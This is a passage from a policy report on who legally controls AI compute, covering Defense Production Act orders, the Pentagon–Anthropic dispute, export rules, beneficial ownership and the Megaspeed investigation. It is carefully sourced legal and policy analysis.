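On December 3, Congress was still negotiating what would follow. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes a plan to combine another stopgap with the annual defense bill. The plan was held up partly by a dispute over money for the war with Iran. The White House had suggested that a new stopgap run through March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

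The act has lapsed before, for most of a year in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. During the second lapse, the loss of the rating system probably affected contractors most, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025). A few sections never expire, including the one that authorizes government reviews of foreign investment and the one that protects companies from liability for obeying an order (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). If Congress missed the December deadline, the government could still block a foreign purchase of a data center but couldn't place a new priority order with one.

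### The Sable pipeline

In March 2026, the Energy Department used the act to restart an oil operation on the California coast over the state's objections. Its pipeline system, owned by the Texas company Sable Offshore, had been idle since a burst in 2015 caused one of the state's worst oil spills. California's fire marshal had rejected Sable's request to restart the system in October 2025 because the company had not finished the required repairs.

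The department then ordered Sable to resume pumping. A Justice Department opinion supported using the act to compel a company to operate an oil field it leases, and Sable leases its field from the federal government. Sable began pumping on March 14, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *High-Ranking White House Officials to Visit Sable Offshore’s Legally Embattled Pipeline Project* (2026).

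Two courts then disagreed about whether the federal order overrides state law. In April, county judge Donna Geck kept in place an injunction that barred the restart until Sable met all state and local rules. She found nothing in the act that lets a company under a federal order break other laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority* (2026). In August, federal judge Stephen Wilson ruled that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the pipeline. He also moved most of the oversight from California to a federal agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026).

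If Wilson's reasoning survives an appeal, it could help the federal government get around state limits on data centers. For example, a federal order to operate a particular site might override New York's moratorium or the Texas pause on grid connections. In September, Trump allowed the Interior and Energy departments to use some of the Defense Production Act's energy powers independently of each other, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), so either department could now issue such orders.

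Wilson also ruled that the state parks department, as landowner, could not deny Sable an easement for four miles of pipe in a state park, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026). A private landlord who tried to evict a cloud company during a defense order might therefore lose, although Wilson didn't have to rule on private leases.

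The judge left the pipeline's safety conditions in place under a new enforcer and fined Sable almost $1.5 million for violating a court-approved agreement on the restart. A cloud company that received an order would be unwise to assume it could ignore its other obligations.

But Sable wanted the order. It had pressed the Trump administration for help, and the order let it do what California would not allow. The case is good evidence of how the government can use the act against a state, but offers almost none about what happens when a company refuses an order.

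### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree. If it didn't, he would use the Defense Production Act to compel it or label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

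The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national defense and the second implied that it was a danger. About an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, the Pentagon chose the label and never tested the compulsion argument in court.

That argument would have been weaker than it looked. The government has a good case for demanding priority on a product that a company already sells. But a version of Claude without Anthropic's limits was arguably a different product, and the limits were arguably part of Anthropic's regular terms of sale, which a buyer has to accept. The government could reply that "services" is a broad word and that private terms shouldn't decide how the military uses what it buys. For a cloud company, the same dispute would be about its acceptable-use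 rules, though an agency that only wanted machines and brought its own software would probably run into fewer of them.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked it, along with Trump's instruction to agencies, and found that the government had probably illegally retaliated against the company for its public position. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Both rulings were preliminary, but they suggest that a company resisting the military does better when it can show retaliation than when it can show only lost business.

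The label could also have affected Anthropic's access to compute. Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together run most of the machines Anthropic uses, are all military contractors. The Pentagon's formal notice was narrower and applied to the use of Claude in military contracts, and the three companies kept serving Anthropic's other customers. If the first version had stood, cloud companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the government could have cut off an AI developer without giving an order to anyone who runs a data center.

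### Other emergency powers

Several older laws give the president some power over parts of a data center.

| Power | When it applies | What it could reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Power plants, backup generators and the delivery of electricity | Covers power, not what the machines run |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Transactions and property in which a foreigner has an interest | Doesn't reach purely American dealings |
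| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Facilities and equipment for wire communication | Written for telephone and telegraph networks |
| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | A company refuses a military order for goods | The plant that could make them | Covers articles and materials, not services |
| Condemnation | Congress has authorized the government to acquire the property | Land and buildings | Generally doesn't reach chips |

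The Energy Department has used the first of these most often. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorized the operator of the Texas grid to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. An order of October 13, 2026, dealt with large electricity users. Such orders can slow or stop a data center's machines by making it produce its own electricity or draw less from the grid, but they can't give the machines to anyone else.

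The emergency economic powers are better suited to cutting off foreigners. On the invented campus, the president could freeze the foreign government fund's interest or stop the cloud company from serving a foreign customer, but he couldn't give the American AI developer's machines to the army. Under these powers, he can confiscate property only during an armed conflict or after an attack, and only if it belongs to the foreigners responsible.

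Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to giving the government power to take over compute. Once the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, the government can use or control wire communication facilities "and associated apparatus and equipment", but must pay the owners. The cables into a data center clearly qualify. Government lawyers could argue that the servers do too, because they send and receive messages. That argument is weak for a cluster that spends months training a model, because its servers communicate mostly with each other.

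### The steel mills and the limits of presidential power

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The mills' presidents stayed on and ran them for the government. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

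Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual guide for such cases. In his account, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. The requisition power in Title II was still in force in 1952, but Truman didn't use its procedures.

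A priority order to a cloud company falls into Jackson's strongest category, because Congress wrote that power into the DPA. A presidential order to seize Amazon's data centers would fall near the weakest, because Congress once authorized such seizures and let the authority expire. The government could dispute that reading, since letting a law lapse doesn't necessarily forbid what it allowed.

The major questions doctrine is a newer limit. The Supreme Court has used it to require clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In February 2026, the court ruled that the emergency economic powers don't allow the president to impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on this doctrine.

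How much the doctrine would matter depends on the size of the order. The law explicitly uses the word "allocate," and taking a fifth of one cluster for a few months resembles what Congress had in mind. Using the same word to justify running every large AI cluster in the country for years would look much more like claiming a new power under an old law. Some judges also think the doctrine shouldn't apply to national security, so a company couldn't count on it in wartime.

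### An order for a fifth of the invented campus

Suppose a campus has 100,000 H100s, and a defense agency wants 20 percent of them for 90 days. That is 20,000 chips, or 43.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the agency would owe about $86 million.

The order would go to the cloud company, since it sells the computing and runs the control plane. The SPV that owns the chips has no engineers, and the landlord supplies only the building. A contracting officer could place a rated order for the 43.2 million chip-hours without involving the White House. If the agency insisted on reserving a fifth of this cluster, regardless of what capacity the cloud company could offer elsewhere, it would probably need the Commerce Department to issue a set-aside.

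The order would affect each contract differently.

| Contract | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Cloud company and AI developer | Gives way for the 20,000 chips |
| Cloud company and another defense customer with the same rating and an earlier order | Doesn't give way |
| SPV's lease of the chips to the cloud company | Continues, with rent still due |
| Bank's loan to the SPV | Continues, but may need a waiver if it limits who can use the chips |
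| Landlord's lease | Continues |

The investment company could not use its vetoes, because they cover only borrowing and a sale of the business. The bank might pose the most difficulty, since the order could put the loan in default. CoreWeave's May loan agreement gives the borrower 90 days to replace a suspended customer contract before the suspension becomes a default. If the campus's loan had the same clause and the order counted as a suspension, the 90 days would run out as the order ended.

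The cloud company's staff would have to move the developer's jobs off the 20,000 chips, clear its data from the machines, and set up separate accounts and network links for the agency. If the work were classified, the people handling it would need security clearances, and the site would need a government authorization that commercial clusters usually lack. Getting these could take longer than 90 days, so an order this short suits unclassified work. No one could force the staff to take part, although the company could reassign them.

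The agency would get the machines without any AI models on them. To run a model from Anthropic or another developer, it would need a license from that developer or a second order, which would raise the questions the Pentagon left open in February.

Even if the developer's training run adapted perfectly to the remaining 80,000 chips, it would complete only 72 days of work in 90. The developer would have a good argument for not paying for the missing chips, because take-or-pay fees normally cover capacity the cloud company makes available. But if it had to rent replacements at short notice for $4 per chip-hour, it would pay about $86 million more than planned, as much as the agency was paying for the original chips. It couldn't recover that from the cloud company, because the DPA protects a company from damages that result from obeying an order.

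Whether the government would owe the developer anything depends on two Supreme Court cases arising from the First World War. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government took a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer lost a contract to buy steel below the market price. The Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government took a power company's electricity, and a paper mill lost water that it had a right to draw from the company's canal. The Court ordered the government to pay because the mill had a property right in the water.

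An AI developer that buys a quantity of computing looks like the steel customer. One that leases specific machines, as Anthropic does from AI XPV Platform, looks more like the paper mill. The government would argue that neither case applies to a priority order, because both involved the seizure of a supplier's output and a priority order is a forced sale.

The developer or the cloud company could ask a federal court to suspend the order before the machines changed hands. The most likely grounds are that the wrong official signed it, that the act had expired, or that the government was punishing a company for its views. A judge would be reluctant to question the military need, and a 90-day order might end before an appeal did. A claim for compensation would go to the Court of Federal Claims afterwards and could take years.

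### Should the government be able to take over AI compute?

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in a 2024 essay series that the US government would run the development of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, largely because private companies could not protect it from foreign spies. Supporters of public control also argue that a few founders and chief executives should not make decisions that could affect everyone. Compute contracts give this argument some support. For example, SpaceX can withdraw about 280,000 H100-equivalents from Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and no public official has a say in the decision.

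The federal government has taken over an industry on this scale before. It ran the country's railroads from the end of 1917 until March 1920, and Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their prewar earnings. The railroads' own staff mostly kept the trains running, much as the steel presidents later ran their mills for Truman.

Opponents doubt that officials would use the power well. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. In the Sable case, Senator Adam Schiff and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi have called for an investigation into possible private contacts and campaign donations between a Sable executive and Trump. Any impropriety there remains an allegation, whereas Judge Lin's finding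 about retaliation against Anthropic came from a court.

A takeover would also make compute harder to finance. Lenders would charge for the risk of the government taking the machines, as they already do for the risk that a customer won't pay. Foreign customers would have another reason to avoid American cloud providers.

Military need is a weak reason to take over the industry, because a priority order can get the Pentagon machines within weeks, at the market price, with people who know how to run them. Protection against foreign spies is a better reason, since a priority order does nothing to stop theft, but the government could require stronger security as a condition of contracts or licenses without running the sites itself. The argument about accountability is the hardest to answer. It supports a law from Congress much more than an emergency order, which would move decisions from a few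 executives to a few officials.

A House bill to renew the DPA until 2031 would allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It cleared its committee 41–0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service thinks this limit could restrict the president, but he could still declare the national emergency himself.

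## How can the real controller of AI compute be traced?

No public register shows who controls a cluster of AI chips. An investigator has to combine company filings, loan documents, customer records and sometimes site visits. Governments wrote most of their rules on hidden owners for bank accounts and exported goods, so the rules focus mainly on shareholders, although a company can use or shut down a data center without holding shares.

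### Beneficial owners

Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The rules usually combine an ownership test, often set at 25 percent of the shares or votes, with a control test that covers anyone who runs the company by other means, such as a right to appoint its directors. US banks must identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account, plus one person with significant responsibility for managing it.

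Chains of companies make the ownership test harder to apply. Suppose a woman owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 40 percent of a cloud company. Multiplying the two gives her 24 percent of the cloud company, just under the threshold. But she can outvote everyone else at the holding company, so she controls how it votes its 40 percent. The control test exists partly for cases like hers.

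On the hypothetical campus, an investor would need 31.25 percent of the investment company to hold 25 percent of the joint venture indirectly. The foreign government's fund has 15 percent, so it would not be identified under the ownership test. Even a larger state fund fits these rules badly because the rules are meant to identify individual people, and a bank often has to settle for the names of the fund's senior managers.

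The United States now collects less information about companies' beneficial owners than it once planned to. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many small companies, including shell companies, to report these owners to the Treasury. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States and let the foreign companies that still had to report leave out their American owners. An SPV formed in Delaware to hold chips therefore doesn't have to report its beneficial owners to the Treasury.

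### The 50 percent rule for exports

Export controls use a higher threshold and have no control test. Before September 2025, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could freely buy American goods if it was a separate company and not listed itself. BIS then issued its Affiliates Rule, which treats a foreign company as listed if listed parties own at least half of it. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds stakes together, so two listed companies with 30 and 20 percent reach the threshold. The rule also counts ownership through chains of companies but doesn't cover companies in the United States.

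The rule applies to each link in an ownership chain separately. If a listed company owns half of a Malaysian holding company, which owns half of a cloud company, which owns half of a data center company, the rule covers all three, even though the listed company's indirect share of the data center company is only 12.5 percent. If the listed company instead owns 49 percent of the holding company, and the holding company fully owns everything below it, the rule covers none of them, even though the listed company's indirect share of the data center company is 49 percent.

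The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025 for a year, as part of a trade deal with China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), China agreed in return to suspend its restrictions on rare earth exports. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension by two months to match an extension of the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not changed the rule, which will return after January 10, 2027 unless the agency acts again.

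### What percentages miss

No ownership check would flag the AI developer on the invented campus, which uses every chip but has no shares in the companies that own the site. The bank has no shares either, but it could take the machines after a default. If the cloud company licensed its control plane from another firm, that firm might be able to disrupt the service by withholding updates or ending the license.

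Ownership percentages are useful to regulators because exporters can often check them in company records before shipping, and a clear threshold leaves less room for argument than a judgment about influence. But a company can avoid the threshold by selling down to 49 percent while keeping a board seat, a veto and the contract to run the site. National Law Review says such ties may still call for closer checks, even though the rule doesn't cover them.

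### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

Identifying customers gets closer to the people who use the chips. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal relied on an order that President Trump signed in 2021 and another that President Biden signed in 2023. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

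That proposal covered American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services, so it would not have reached a Singaporean company that bought its own chips and rented them out. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does reach such a company, because it applies to the chips themselves. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers are Chinese or from another country under a US arms embargo. If the data center can't or won't give enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign.

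According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects data centers to check where a customer has its headquarters and who directly or indirectly owns or controls it. The rule also covers computing that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. A Chinese developer could still pay a locally owned company in Singapore to sign the contract, and the data center would have to work out whose models it was training. This is hard to determine from a passport copy and a list of shareholders, and confidential computing would make it harder.

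### What the records show about Megaspeed

A shareholder register can reveal little about who controls a company, as in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that lost its space in a Malaysian data center in April 2026. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), a Reuters report based on company filings, states that Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023. Its only shareholder is Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023, and both companies list the same two Singaporean citizens as their only officers.

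Megaspeed grew very fast for a company with two listed officers. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Its cash flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investments in 2024, so most of the money for the new assets probably came from lenders, suppliers or customers.

One lender was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Apex made the loan in 2024 through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had about $2.14 billion in assets at the end of that year. Alibaba was reportedly also a customer, so the Alibaba group may have rented Megaspeed's machines and had a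 lender's claim on them without appearing among Megaspeed's shareholders.

The list of officers also doesn't reliably show who ran Megaspeed. Press accounts say Alice Huang stepped down as managing director in late 2023, but US officials say they interviewed her as the company's chief executive in June 2025. The company says she left that August.

### Allegations and findings

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

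The case became public in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and might have helped Chinese companies get them. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which it described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, describes 7Road more cautiously as a gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. Singapore's police said in October that they were also investigating Megaspeed.

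A year later, on October 29, 2026, the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned four days later. He was back in his job by November 23, after President Trump had lobbied the board.

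The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on the day of his return, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that a supplier can cut off a customer without public notice, so Megaspeed's landlords and lenders could have checked every government list during that time and found nothing.

| Claim | Who makes it | What was established by early December 2026 |
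|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips | New York Times | Its filings show assets of $3 billion, which fits the claim |
| Megaspeed has a Chinese parent | Senator Cotton | Its former name was 7Road International, but its listed owner is Singaporean |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | US investigators suspect it | No charges; Megaspeed denies it, and Nvidia says it found no proof |
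| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US intelligence officials, according to the Times | The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion; China calls the claim groundless |
| Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies | Several news reports | Widely reported, but the US government has not said whether it was legal |

The Entity List decision doesn't settle the smuggling claim. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that US officials noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers could hold. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could undisclosed sites or chips sitting in a warehouse.

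The accounts also differ on why the case moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department. The Times reported that Commerce agents had worked on it for months until Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and that the transfer took place in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family influenced him.

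The 50 percent rule would have helped only partly in this case. Had it been in force, listing Swiftdata would have automatically covered Megaspeed and any foreign subsidiaries it owned at least half of. With the rule suspended, the department named the companies one by one. It would have had to name Apex anyway, since Apex's known tie to Megaspeed is a loan. Listing Apex also doesn't restrict its parent, Alibaba, because the rule covers a listed company's subsidiaries, not its owners. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake, saying Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

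The listing probably weakens Apex's position as a lender. If Speedmatrix failed to repay, Apex would likely need a US license to take the chips, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

### Why Chinese companies rent abroad

The claim that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies is legally separate from the claim that it smuggled chips. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. In 2025, BIS rescinded the one rule that might have limited this trade.

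A Chinese company that rented machines in Malaysia could train its models without moving a chip across a border. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance did so, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, The New York Times reported that a Malaysian data center known as A201 is due to open in 2027 and supply a large Chinese technology company. The site's operator would probably now need a US license.

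Megaspeed's chips therefore raise three legal questions, each of which needs different evidence:

- Did any chips go to China? Inspectors can answer this by counting the chips and matching their serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records.
- Does Megaspeed have a Chinese ultimate parent? If it does, selling it advanced chips was already restricted, even if they never left Malaysia. The answer depends on who is behind Swiftdata.
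- Who rented the machines? Customer contracts, invoices and account records would show this.

BIS now says that an October 2023 rule already prohibited renting AI compute to Chinese companies. National Law Review is skeptical because the rule didn't expressly mention computing as a service. If courts accept the agency's reading, Megaspeed could face penalties for its rental business even if no one proves that it smuggled chips.

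### Scoring the invented campus

The six questions from the start of this report reveal more about who controls compute than a shareholder list does. In the table, a party gets one point for each power it can lawfully exercise, even if the power covers only some of the machines or requires someone else's consent. A party gets no point for a veto alone or for anything it could do only by breaking a contract.

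The default column assumes that the SPV has stopped repaying the bank, no company has filed for bankruptcy, and the cloud company's lease of the chips ranks behind the loan. The emergency column assumes a defense order covering a fifth of the chips for 90 days.

| Party | Ordinary times | Default | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 4: exclude, stop, inspect, reassign | 4: the same, until the bank acts | 4: the same, within the limits of the order |
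| AI developer | 2: use, stop its own jobs | 2: the same, until the bank acts | 2: the same, on four-fifths of the chips |
| Bank | 0 | 4: exclude, stop, reassign, sell | 0 |
| US government | 0 | 0 | 4: use, exclude, stop and reassign, on a fifth of the chips |
| SPV | 1: sell, with the bank's consent | 0 | 1: sell, with the bank's consent |
| Landlord | 1: inspect, from power use only | 1: the same | 1: the same |
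| Investment company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign government's fund | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The investment company scores zero throughout, although it owns 80 percent of the joint venture and would count as the controller under a test based on shares. Its vetoes could still matter in a negotiation over new loans. The SPV nominally owns the chips but never scores more than one.

The cloud company and the bank have equal scores but not equal control. The cloud company can use its powers within minutes with its own staff, while the bank would have to hire an operator or take the machines out of service. If the SPV filed for bankruptcy, the automatic stay would suspend all four of the bank's powers. The scores also depend on the contracts. If the AI developer had a right to sublet, it would gain a point for reassigning. If the bank had promised to honor the cloud company's lease, it could sell the chips only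 with the tenant in place and would lose its other three points.

### Owner, user, or whoever can stop the machines

A worldwide count of compute needs a simpler rule than six questions. The main options are to credit each chip to its legal owner, the company that uses it daily, or whoever can stop its use.

| Count by | Invented campus | Megaspeed's chips | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | The SPV | Megaspeed or a subsidiary such as Speedmatrix | Invoices, serial numbers, company registers and records of lenders' claims |
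| Daily user | The AI developer | Its customers, reportedly including Alibaba | Customer contracts, billing and usage records, and the customers' ultimate parents |
| Whoever can stop them | The cloud company, and in some cases the bank or the landlord | Megaspeed, its landlords, and possibly Apex after a default | Contracts, loan terms, administrator rights, power arrangements and the laws of each country involved |

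Counting chips by owner is the easiest method to apply consistently, because a chip normally has one legal owner and the shares add up to 100 percent. Tax authorities and lenders need this count. But it would produce a long list of special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) with no staff, unless it credits their chips to the companies behind them, as Epoch AI's count does.

Counting chips by user is better for questions about who can build advanced AI. It would have shown Chinese companies' use of chips in Southeast Asia, which an owner count attributes to firms in Singapore or Malaysia. But a user count goes out of date quickly when customers can leave on 90 days' notice, and nearly all the data is in private contracts and billing systems. It is also weak evidence of what would happen in a dispute, since a tenant that uses every chip today may be unable to keep using them.

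Counting whoever can stop the machines makes the most sense for governments and customers worried about sanctions, war or a hostile supplier. Several parties can often stop the same chip, so the result would have to be a list for each site of the parties and the conditions under which each could act, rather than a set of market shares. Whoever compiles the list would also have to decide whether to include parties that could stop the machines only unlawfully, such as a landlord cutting the power to a paying tenant.

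Texas and Malaysia have moved to collect some of this data from data centers, but it will be held in separate files. The US remote-access rule leaves most of its records with the companies.
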